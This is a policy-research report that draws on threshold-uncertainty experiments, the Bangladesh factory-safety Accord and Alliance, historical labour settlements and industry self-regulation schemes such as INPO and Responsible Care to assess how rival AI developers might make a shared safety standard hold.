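Guaranteeing safety in the third version would have taken only five more chips than in the second, or €0.50 per player. Cooperation failed because an extra chip was worth less to its buyer than it cost. After the cheap chips are gone, another chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip lowers the chance by only 5 points, which is worth €0.75. Buying another chip is therefore worthwhile only if the range is narrower than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

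This is a problem for rules that require developers to stop just before their models become dangerous. If nobody can locate that point within a narrow range, each developer can reasonably think that its own next step probably won't be the one that crosses it. Better testing of models would narrow the range, but this might not help until the range is very narrow. Narrowing the experimental range from 100–200 to 140–160 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty but didn't save any of the groups.

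In theory, a larger potential loss would also help sustain cooperation. If each player stood to lose €30, the dividing line would move to about 31.6 chips, and cooperation should survive in every version except the one with the widest range. Developers who expect a catastrophe that would ruin them too should therefore keep cooperating under more uncertainty than those who expect only one quarter of poor earnings.

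Developers can also agree on a limit and penalise anyone who crosses it, even though the true danger point is unknown. Each developer then faces a known penalty at a known point. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement for climate change, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol as an example that worked. It requires a limit that everyone can measure, and OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Kaplan disagree on that point.

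### Competing buyers enforce a safety law

The best field evidence comes from Bangladesh's clothing industry. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers, Bangladesh required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. The government did little to enforce the law. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a coalition of 29 competing retailers and brands including Walmart, Target and Gap, agreed to enforce it on its members' suppliers. A factory that failed to comply with the Alliance's programmes could lose all 29 customers at once, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories in five and a half years.

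For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) persuaded the Alliance to choose at random which factories it would deal with first. The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. In 41 of them, the Alliance trained committee members for two days, approved an action plan and monitored the committee for six months. Factories had to send evidence of each required activity within two or three days, and inspectors sometimes visited unannounced. The other 43 factories went through the programme after the study. None of the factories knew they were in an experiment.

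Researchers visited each factory at the start, after about five months and after about ten. The intensive monitoring had ended by the last visit. Four factories dropped out, leaving 80 in the main results. The compliance and safety figures below combine many measures and are given in standard deviations, a unit based on how much factories normally differ.

| Difference from the factories that waited | After about 5 months | After about 10 months |
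|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Safety indicators | +0.16 | +0.08 (could be chance) |
| Total wages paid | −1.3% (could be chance) | −1.7% (could be chance) |
| Employment | −0.8% (could be chance) | +0.6% (could be chance) |
| Output per hour worked | +5.8% (could be chance) | −1.4% (could be chance) |

The output figures leave out one factory that partly shut down during the study. Including that factory makes the early gain look larger, but the gain still disappears later.

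Compliance improved, but only partially. After five months, 56% of committees in the monitored factories had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% in the others. Workers there were 9–18% more likely to use protective equipment and machines with proper guards. In the 62 factories with usable records, about 15% fewer workers visited the medical clinic each day, which Boudreau treats as only suggestive. The safety effect later shrank, but this is hard to interpret because the waiting factories also improved, possibly in preparation for their own turn.

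Factory owners had strongly resisted the committees, yet the trial found no clear negative effect on wages, jobs, productivity or prices. Boudreau suggests that owners may have feared that workers with more power would demand higher pay. So an industry's resistance to a standard is not good evidence that the standard is expensive. AI developers' complaints about the cost of a safety rule deserve scepticism too, at least until someone has measured that cost.

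But these committees were cheap. The monitored factories made no faster progress on the building repairs that the Alliance also required, which were often expensive, although a quarter of the factories had already finished at least 90% of the repairs and so had less room to improve. A rule that delays a flagship AI model by months would also be expensive, which makes it much more like the repairs than the committees.

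Most of the improvement came from factories that were already well run, as measured by how often managers met workers to discuss production. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in those factories and by only 0.08 in the rest, where workers temporarily became less satisfied with their jobs. If AI companies are similar, outside enforcement will improve compliance less at the developers people worry about most than at those that already have competent safety teams.

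Monitoring also missed many failures to comply. By the second visit, 36 monitored factories had started the programme, but in 13 of them the committee had not done a risk assessment. The Alliance had recorded all 13 as having done one. In a few cases managers had done the assessment themselves, and in a couple the factory had falsified the record. The Alliance relied heavily on evidence that the factories sent in, while the researchers visited the factories and asked. This is a good argument for using embedded evaluators rather than relying on AI developers' reports about themselves.

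The trial is limited as evidence about rivals because it tested powerful buyers policing their suppliers and took the agreement among the buyers as given. It also couldn't show whether committees prevent deaths or disasters, because no workers died in the participating factories during the study.

### Games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies racing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An outside interviewer asked the three senior facilitators what they had seen.

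In the games, company teams often stressed safety to governments but gave it low priority internally. They usually cooperated only when a government formed a public-private partnership with them or nationalised them. Even after teams agreed to slow down, deception was common and trust was hard to establish. In many games, teams stole each other's model weights and algorithms. Still, the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors.

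These are the recollections of three people who helped run the game, and there was no comparison group. One of the game's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its rules may steer players toward a dangerous race. The players also had nothing at stake. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give a useful list of ways an agreement can go wrong, but the games can't show how often each would happen.

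The players were at least people who made their own choices, whereas the teams in the models by Han and colleagues were simulated agents programmed to copy successful rivals. Language models can also play the parts of companies and governments, and thousands of such games would cost little to run. Their moves would be evidence of how those language models respond to a description of a race. Researchers would have to show that executives choose in the same way before using the games to learn anything about them.

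### From students and factories to AI developers

The gap between a student playing for €15 and a company with billions at stake may matter less than it seems. In the threshold experiment, the dividing line of 15.8 chips depends only on the ratio between the loss and the cost of preventing it, so it would stay the same if every sum of money were a billion times larger. Real executives might still respond differently to the same ratio. They have advisers and months to think, so they would probably be better than students at finding ways to cheat. They might also be less willing to turn down a profitable agreement just because a rival gains more from it, although the long-standing dislike between some leaders of AI companies could have the opposite effect.

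A bigger problem is that breaches in the laboratory were either too easy to see or impossible. In the sanctions experiment, every player saw what the others had contributed after each round, and in the Amsterdam experiment the computer made members keep their word. Students also couldn't lobby to change the rules or challenge a penalty in court. Only the Bangladesh trial tested enforcers who had to find out for themselves what the factories were doing, and their records were wrong about more than a third of the factories that had started the programme.

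The Alliance also had power over factories that few organisations have over an AI developer. Its members bought from more than 600 factories and could replace one that they suspended. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a group of chip suppliers, cloud companies and large customers who all refused to deal with a developer that broke the rules. But customers who rely on one of five leading developers would find it much harder to replace, and Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud.

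## Labour settlements that bound competing employers

The retailers in the Bangladesh factory trial had already joined forces when it began, so the trial couldn't show how rivals come to accept a common rule. Labour history has many examples of rival employers doing so, usually through multi-employer bargaining, in which an association generally negotiates with the union for all the employers.

A settlement that covers rival employers together helps them as well as the union, because the firms that sign don't lose business to firms that refused. Under American labour law, an employer that has joined a group for a round of bargaining generally can't leave without consent, even if the talks deadlock, but it can stay out of the next round.

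### The coal owners who would not negotiate

In 1902, much of the north-eastern United States heated its homes with anthracite, a hard coal that burns with little smoke. Nearly all of it came from one corner of Pennsylvania, where a few railroads with close financial ties owned most of the mines. In May, more than 140,000 miners struck for higher pay, shorter hours and recognition of their union, the United Mine Workers. The owners refused to meet the union's leaders.

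These owners had little reason to worry about undercutting one another. They objected to sharing control with a union, and they still objected after five months of lost production.

Then winter approached and coal ran short. President Theodore Roosevelt called both sides to Washington, and when the owners still wouldn't bargain, he planned for the army to seize and run the mines. The owners then agreed to accept the ruling of a commission, though they tried to control who sat on it. Roosevelt gave the seat meant for an "eminent sociologist" to E. E. Clark, the head of the railway conductors' union, according to the history site ExplorePAHistory.

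The miners went back to work on 23 October, before anyone knew the terms. The commission spent three months hearing 558 witnesses and announced its award in March 1903. Contract miners, who were paid by the amount of coal they dug, got a 10% raise, and many other workers got a shorter day. Miners had long suspected the companies of underweighing their coal, so the award also let them pay for their own checkers at the scales.

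The commission created a six-man board of conciliation, with three members from each side, to handle later disputes. If the board deadlocked, a federal judge would name an umpire, and nobody could strike or lock out workers while a case was pending. The commission declined to make the owners recognise the union. But organisations representing most of the miners in each district picked the workers' members, so the owners still had to deal with union men on the board.

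The award expired on 31 March 1906, but later agreements kept the board going. Two decades after the strike, Time magazine reported that the award had been the basis of every negotiation since. Some parties broke the agreements, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1916) devoted a section of its study of the coalfield to these violations. Large strikes still occurred in 1906, 1912, 1920 and 1922, all years in which an agreement expired. The board therefore seems to have kept the peace fairly well while a contract was in force, but it couldn't settle the terms of the next one.

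### The cloakmakers' Protocol of Peace

New York's cloak trade, by contrast, consisted of many small shops, and anyone with a few sewing machines could open another. In July 1910, between 60,000 and 70,000 cloakmakers walked out, according to The Forward's *Reaping the Peace Dividend*. Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, and the banker Jacob Schiff tried to mediate, with little success at first. In September the union and the manufacturers' association signed an agreement known as the Protocol of Peace.

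Solomon's *The Collapse of the Protocol* lists the Protocol's new features as a preferential union shop, a system of industrial courts and a Joint Board of Sanitary Control. In a preferential shop, employers had to choose a union member over an equally qualified outsider. The courts, which replaced strikes as the way to settle grievances, were committees drawn from both sides, with a Board of Arbitration under Brandeis above them. The Protocol also abolished home work, according to Labor Arts' *Garment Workers Strike, 1910*, so manufacturers could no longer send sewing to families in tenements.

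The Joint Board was the closest thing in the agreement to a safety regulator. It had two members from the employers, two from the union and three from the public. It wrote standards for fire exits, light and ventilation, and sent inspectors into the shops. It could not fine anyone, but if an owner refused to make repairs, the union could call the workers out on strike, which let the inspectors stay neutral.

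Most cloakmakers were paid by the piece, and every new style needed a new price, so each season brought new arguments over pay. Solomon counted the failure to deal with pieceworkers among the Protocol's main faults, along with inefficient arbitration. Workers had given up the right to strike over grievances in exchange for hearings that proved slow. The biography *Justice Louis Dembitz Brandeis* describes how a fight between the union's radical local leaders and its more conservative national leaders grew worse after the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of March 1911. By the end, many members were glad to be rid of the agreement.

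Solomon also thought the manufacturers never truly supported the Protocol, and they had reason not to. It bound the association's members, but small contractors outside the association could pay less, work longer hours and skip the repairs. A member could undercut the others by sending work to these contractors. Strict enforcement against members alone would have made matters worse, because cloaks would have cost more to make at the firms that complied.

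The Protocol had no end date, so there was no set time for revising the terms, and either side could leave when it felt strong enough. The manufacturers withdrew in May 1915. In July, New York's mayor called together prominent citizens, including Brandeis, to rescue the agreement. A lockout and a strike followed in 1916, and by August the Protocol had ended.

The Joint Board of Sanitary Control continued for several more years, probably because requirements for fire exits, unlike piece rates for new styles, didn't need renegotiating every season. Meanwhile, the Triangle fire had led New York State to set up a Factory Investigating Commission, whose proposals became laws that also applied to shops the Protocol had never covered.

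### The Bangladesh Accord

Unions and campaign groups were asking clothing brands to sign a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh two years before the Rana Plaza factory collapse. The Clean Clothes Campaign, one of those groups, says that Gap contributed to the text but then declined to sign, and announced in October 2012 that it would keep monitoring its own suppliers. Only PVH and Tchibo signed, and the agreement never took effect because it needed four companies.

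Rana Plaza collapsed in April 2013. Within weeks, dozens of brands had signed a more detailed agreement, and almost 200 eventually did (Paton, 2021, *Fears for Bangladesh garment workers as safety agreement nears an end*).

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) ran for five years. An independent chief inspector decided what each factory had to repair and was required to publish every inspection report within six weeks. The brands that signed it had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs on a fixed timetable, and to drop any supplier that kept refusing after a warning. They had to pay for the inspections, up to $500,000 each per year, and to agree terms that let factories afford the repairs.

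A brand could have met all these duties at little cost by moving its orders to another country. To prevent this, the signatories promised to keep buying about as much as before from their main suppliers for two years, as long as the business remained viable.

A steering committee ruled on disputes first. Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair. Either party could then appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrators' decision. This gave IndustriALL and UNI, the two global union federations that signed, a way to pursue a brand at home over hazards in Dhaka, such as a locked fire door.

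In 2016 the unions brought two arbitration cases, each against a brand whose name the tribunal kept secret. The tribunal accepted the claims for hearing, and both brands settled before the hearing, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018). The unions had argued that one of the brands let repairs fall behind and didn't make them affordable for its suppliers. That brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, and $300,000 to a fund for workers, according to Textile World's *Global Unions Reach $2.3 Million Bangladesh Accord Settlement With Multinational Brand*. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 a factory, so the money alone can't have been much of a deterrent to a large retailer.

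Each case took more than a year to settle. A fire door is usually still useful if it is installed a year late, though the people in the building shouldn't have to wait that long. An AI developer could train and release several models in that time, so a similar contract between developers would need an arbitrator who can order a halt within days and decide the full case later.

### Repairs, courts and successors

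Paton reported that by 2021 the Accord had carried out more than 38,000 inspections, factories had fixed over 120,000 hazards, and nearly 200 factories had lost their contracts. The programme is still running, and on 30 September 2026 it covered 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers and had an average repair rate of 81%, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* (2026).

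The last repairs take longest. In November 2025, only 655 of 1,881 factories had finished all the repairs listed in their first inspection, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *RSC Monthly Report November 2025* (2026). The average is hard to compare over time because some factories leave, others join with all their repairs still to do, and the Accord's steering committee changed the calculation in January 2026.

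Factories can report far more repairs than inspectors have confirmed. By June 2026, inspectors had found 23,871 boiler faults. Factories had reported 73% of them as fixed, but inspectors had confirmed only 13%, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Regular follow-up visits for boilers began only in June 2025, so much of this gap is probably an inspection backlog. A factory's report was not enough to keep the most dangerous boilers running. Of the 641 with critical faults, inspectors had confirmed repairs to 51%, and the rest were shut down, some permanently.

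It is harder to say how many lives the Accord saved. The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster* lists 10 deaths in garment factories in 2018, two in 2019, one in 2020 and 13 in 2021. A single fire can greatly change numbers this small, and death counts can't show whether repairs prevented another collapse like Rana Plaza.

The most serious threat to the Accord came from factory owners, who had to do the repairs but had no vote on the steering committee. An LSE blog post on the dispute called the lack of "shared responsibility" a weakness that fed opposition. In 2018, Bangladesh's High Court issued a restraining order that would have stopped the Accord's work in the country from 30 November, as the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Response to today's High Court hearing on the Bangladesh Accord* explains. The Accord won several delays. *Bangladesh Court Gives Watchdog another Year Overseeing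 Safety at Garment Factories* (Chowdhury, 2019) reported that the dispute ended when the Supreme Court accepted a deal between the Accord and the factory owners' association that gave the Accord 281 more working days.

The RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, a new national body, took over the inspections in June 2020. Factory owners, brands and labour groups each hold a third of the seats on its board. This arrangement probably saved the programme, but it gave factory owners a share in running the body that inspects them. If the leading AI developers wrote a standard that smaller developers had to follow, they could expect similar resistance and might have to make a similar concession.

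The contract between brands and unions also needed renewing. In May 2021 the unions walked out of talks ten days before it was due to expire, and the parties extended it for three months at the last minute. Only 77 brands had signed its successor, the International Accord, when it took effect that September. The number had recovered to 199 by October 2023, according to IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* (2023), and reached 300 in September 2026, by the International Accord's own count.

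The part of the International Accord that covers Bangladesh expires on 31 December 2026. In April, brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal, according to a statement published with the Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026).

### The Alliance, a looser rival

The Accord gave unions the right to take its members to arbitration, but the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, the retailers' coalition in the factory trial, did not. Paton calls the Alliance the less constraining of the two.

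The Alliance's repair record was no worse than the Accord's. In 2018, factories had dealt with about 90% of problems under the Alliance and 84% under the Accord, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*. By then the Alliance had dropped 168 of its roughly 600 factories (more than a quarter) and the Accord 96 of its roughly 1,800 (about a twentieth), according to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*. These removals explain part of the difference, because dropping the worst factories raises a scheme's average without making the workers in them safer.

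The government ran a third scheme, for factories that supplied neither group. Of its 754 factories, only 14% had fixed more than half of their problems, Devex reported. These were probably poorer factories to begin with. Still, Bair, Anner and Blasi (2020), in *The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh*, also found that the Accord achieved more for safety than the Sustainability Compact, the main public reform of those years. Factories in both private schemes faced the threat of losing customers, which seems to have done more than the right to arbitration to get the doors and wiring fixed.

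The difference in legal duties later affected whether each agreement continued. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018 with 428 factories fully repaired, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018), and its members said they would hire a local company to monitor their suppliers. Nobody outside the companies had the standing to make them continue together. The Accord nearly ended more than once, but the unions that were party to the contract kept demanding a successor.

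### Writers, actors and AI

Hollywood studios compete for audiences but bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for almost five months and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for almost four. The use of AI was one of the main disputes in both strikes.

The writers' contract stops a studio from treating AI output as a writer's work or as source material, which could have cut the human writer's pay and credit. The contract doesn't ban AI, but a studio can't make a writer use it and must tell a writer when material it provides came from AI. Actors won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital replica of them. SAG-AFTRA (2023) announced that 78% of the actors who voted approved their contract.

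In 2026 both unions renewed their contracts without a strike. The writers needed only three weeks of talks, according to TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official* (2026). Their new contract runs until May 2030 and keeps all the AI protections of 2023, according to the WGA's summary (2026). It also requires a studio to notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' scripts, or the films made from them, to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but the summary mentions no right to refuse it.

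The actors went further by restricting the use of performers generated entirely by AI. Producers may use one only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The union expects this test and an arbitration clause to limit such performers to a few unusual cases. That depends on how arbitrators interpret "significant additional value", because producers will presumably argue that large savings qualify.

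The AI terms survived their first renewal and became a little stricter. The writers had limited leverage because work was scarce and their health fund was running short of money, and they used much of it to win at least $321 million for the fund. When AI rules share a contract with pay and health insurance, there is always some risk that they will be traded away for gains on those terms. A safety standard for AI developers would run the same risk if it were negotiated as part of a package with other things the parties wanted.

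### Does confrontation produce firmer terms?

Every one of these settlements followed a strike or a disaster, and most of the firms resisted until resisting became expensive. This is weaker evidence for confrontation than it looks, because famous cases are mostly successes. Some 350,000 American steelworkers struck for union recognition in 1919 and gave up months later with nothing, which left no agreement to study. Few historians study agreements reached without conflict, either.

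Comparisons within one industry are more useful. Gap took part in long, apparently friendly talks about a binding agreement but didn't sign it. After Rana Plaza, many of its competitors signed a similar agreement within a few weeks. But the disaster and the campaign against the brands happened at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, and Gap still chose the looser Alliance despite both.

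The Accord and the Alliance started in the same country and year, after the same collapse. The brands that dealt with unions accepted firmer duties, but each company chose which scheme to join, so these may also have been the brands that minded such duties least. The firmer duties made no obvious difference to repairs.

The cloakmakers are more direct evidence against the claim. They held an enormous strike and won an ambitious agreement, but lost it within six years. Hollywood's unions tightened their AI terms in 2026 without striking, although the studios surely remembered the 2023 strikes.

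These cases better fit the narrower claim that pressure helps get firms to let an outsider enforce a promise against them, which they seldom volunteer to do. Whether the promise then lasts depends mostly on other things.

### What the longer-lived agreements had

| Agreement | Rivals left outside | Who checked | Who pushed for enforcement | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthracite award | Few | Miners' own checkers, for coal weights | The miners' union | Fixed terms, with strikes at several expiries |
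| Protocol of Peace | Many small contractors | A joint board with public members | The garment union | No end date |
| Bangladesh Accord | Non-signing brands and their suppliers | An independent inspectorate | Global union federations | Fixed terms, with successors since 2018 |
| Alliance | Brands outside it | Inspectors working for the scheme | Its member brands | Closed in 2018 |
| Hollywood contracts | Producers that never signed | No outside inspector for AI use | Writers' and actors' unions | Fixed terms, renewed in 2026 |

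Coverage was probably the main reason the coal award and the Protocol had different outcomes. A coal owner who paid the higher wage had few competitors outside the award, while a cloak manufacturer had competitors nearby that the Protocol did not bind. In Bangladesh, between 800 and 1,000 factories belonged to neither trade association and no scheme inspected them, according to The Financial Express. At least 16 people died behind locked exits in a fire in the Mirpur district of Dhaka, at premises that, as far as the International Accord knew, supplied none of its signatories.

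The state can extend a labour standard to every employer in an industry, but only within its borders. In November 2026, after weeks of sometimes violent protests, a government-appointed board raised the minimum wage in Bangladesh's garment industry by 36%, as AFP's *Bangladesh garment workers win 36% wage rise after weeks of protests* (2026) reported. From January 2027, when the rise takes effect, no factory there can lawfully undercut another by paying less than 17,000 taka a month. Yet the owners' association said orders worth $254 million had gone to other countries during the unrest. American AI developers under a strict national rule would similarly worry about losing business to Chinese ones.

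Independent checking matters most where the people a rule protects can't see a breach. A miner could watch the scales, but a screenwriter can't easily tell whether a studio executive's notes came from a chatbot and has to rely on the studio to say so. The writers' 2026 deal funds audits of residuals (royalty-like payments), but the WGA's summary mentions no audits of AI use.

The Accord also shows how developers could get past their disagreement over what to measure, which has held them up. The brands and unions agreed on who would inspect and how to appoint that person, then bound themselves to do what the inspector found necessary under recognised building standards, rather than listing repairs in the contract. Developers could likewise agree on an evaluator and let the evaluator choose the tests. This would be riskier for them than it was for the brands, because engineers know far more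 about when a building will collapse than anyone knows about when an AI model becomes dangerous.

Someone also has to care enough about enforcing the rule to keep pressing for it. When the Accord's sister programme in Pakistan came up for renewal in January 2026, four brands, including Hugo Boss, refused to sign, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026). Unions and campaigners spent months publicising blocked exits and other hazards at Hugo Boss's suppliers. In October the company announced that it would return in January 2027, according to TexTalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026). In AI, rival developers and the developers' own staff are the natural candidates to press for enforcement. A rival has an obvious reason to report a breach, but it may prefer to use the breach as an excuse to start racing again.

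Renewal dates helped these agreements adapt but also nearly ended some of them. A fixed term gives both sides a chance to repair bad provisions, but everyone knows when the next dispute will come. To address this in the coalfields, the federal commission whose findings Time reported in the 1920s proposed that agreements renew automatically unless one side asked for changes 90 days before expiry. If the parties had not settled by 60 days before expiry, the President would order an investigation and publish the facts.

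The International Accord has adopted part of this idea. Its main agreement since 2023 runs for three years and then renews automatically for three more. That suits building safety, where the dangers change slowly. Hollywood's move from three-year to four-year contracts is riskier for its AI clauses, because anything the unions failed to foresee in 2026 will generally have to wait until 2030. AI developers would need to revise their technical limits far more often, preferably without reopening the whole contract. They would also need the old terms to stay in force while they negotiated new ones, since a rival that pulled ahead during even a short lapse might never have to return to the agreement.

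## How industries have policed their own safety

The unions in these labour settlements could strike or take an employer to arbitration. An industry that sets up its own safety scheme may have no such outsider, leaving the companies to decide how hard to press one another. Five American schemes had very different enforcers. Nuclear plants inspected each other, chemical companies graded themselves, and carmakers reported to organisations that publicly tracked their progress. The federal government backed the industry codes of 1933, and stockbrokers answer to a private body with legal powers.

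### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a presidential panel (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). Every American utility that runs a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and funds it through dues.

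INPO sends teams of about 20 people to inspect each plant. The owner gets a report, and utility chief executives see every plant's grade at a conference, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session where the plants are ranked from best to worst. The public doesn't see the grades.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why nuclear utilities accepted safety grading by their own industry. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every reactor in the country, so the worst-run plant put every utility at risk. Executives therefore had good reason to care how other utilities ran their plants, and to be ashamed of a low grade in front of peers who shared that concern.

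The utilities were also unusually free to help each other. Most sold electricity to captive customers at prices set by state regulators, so they lost nothing by showing another utility how to run its plant better. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, list this limited competition and the small number of companies among the reasons for INPO's success. A third reason is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

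Peer pressure in the US nuclear industry had limits without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

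Insurance also gives INPO leverage over utilities. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. He also argues that the Price-Anderson Act, which makes all reactor owners contribute after a very costly accident at any one reactor, made utilities insure each other, which drove them to create INPO. That explanation fits today's industry better than the industry of 1979, when an owner owed at most $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere, compared with more than $150 million now. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) also points out that the charges are essentially flat, so they don't reward good behaviour.

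American reactors became much more reliable. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and none by the 2000s, and average output rose from roughly 60% of capacity to about 90%. It is very hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined at about the same time, so there were no outsiders for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Owners also had a financial reason to improve reliability, because they make more money when a reactor keeps running. The case for INPO therefore rests mostly on Rees's history, which can show how a low grade or a letter to the board changed a particular company, but not how many accidents INPO prevented.

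INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it.

Unlike many industry bodies, INPO does not lobby. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, wrote safety standards for offshore drilling and was also the oil industry's chief lobbyist. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that the institute's lobbying had compromised its standard-setting. One industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach. The government had been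 copying these standards into federal regulations.

### Chemical companies that graded themselves

The chemical industry lost the public's trust after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care and made every member adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

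The codes specified what companies should organise but not what they should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

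King and Lenox tested whether this worked. Since 1987, factories have had to report their toxic emissions to a federal database, the Toxic Release Inventory. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals from it by how dangerous each was. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and compared each plant's emissions with that estimate. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

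Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme started. In the simpler comparison, they then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter comparison, which accounted for lasting differences between companies, showed no clear effect in either direction. But it relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The chemical industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But members of Responsible Care improved no faster than they had before the program began, while non-members improved faster than before. King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined to hide poor performance, since membership made it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

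Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, thought this evidence was too unreliable. Some of it relied on plants to report changes in their output, but a plant whose output had dropped by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. They also worried that if companies join because they are struggling to cut pollution and want help, members will compare badly with non-members even if the programme works.

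Researchers have studied Responsible Care's effect on a plant's pollution by looking at the company's other plants. If pressure from local regulators in New Jersey pushes a company into the programme, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. A change in the Louisiana plant's pollution is therefore better evidence of the programme's effect.

Membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, did not reduce pollution across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher than that of comparable non-members. The average plant was cutting this figure by about 6% a year, so joining set plants back by roughly a year. The method assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up another. This is awkward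 for a programme meant to spread good practice, though Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical checks were designed to catch violations of the assumption.

By contrast, the same two economists found that membership reduced accidents at chemical plants by about two-thirds over the same years. The likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, so the company has its own reasons to use good advice on preventing one, while much of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on the neighbours. This is encouraging for AI safety measures that protect the developer itself, such as security against theft, but discouraging for those that mainly protect everyone else.

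By 2002 the association had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, as an industry spokesman told the Duke Chronicle for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Members later had to have outside auditors certify their management systems as well. Neither pollution study can show whether these checks helped, because their data end before the checks took effect. They may not have, since an auditor can certify that a company has a proper system for managing its emissions without requiring those emissions to fall. The association had also abolished its public advisory panel in 2000, as a former panel member complains in *Environmental Ethics*.

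### Carmakers and the braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to spot an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to fit it to nearly all their new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, brokered the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

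Each company pledged to equip at least 95% of its lighter vehicles with automatic emergency braking by the production year that began in September 2022. The pledge had no fines or interim targets, but every company filed a yearly report and the two brokers published the results by name. In the year to August 2017, only 30% of new vehicles had the technology, according to NHTSA. NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* reported that a year later, ten of the 20 companies had fitted it to more than half their vehicles.

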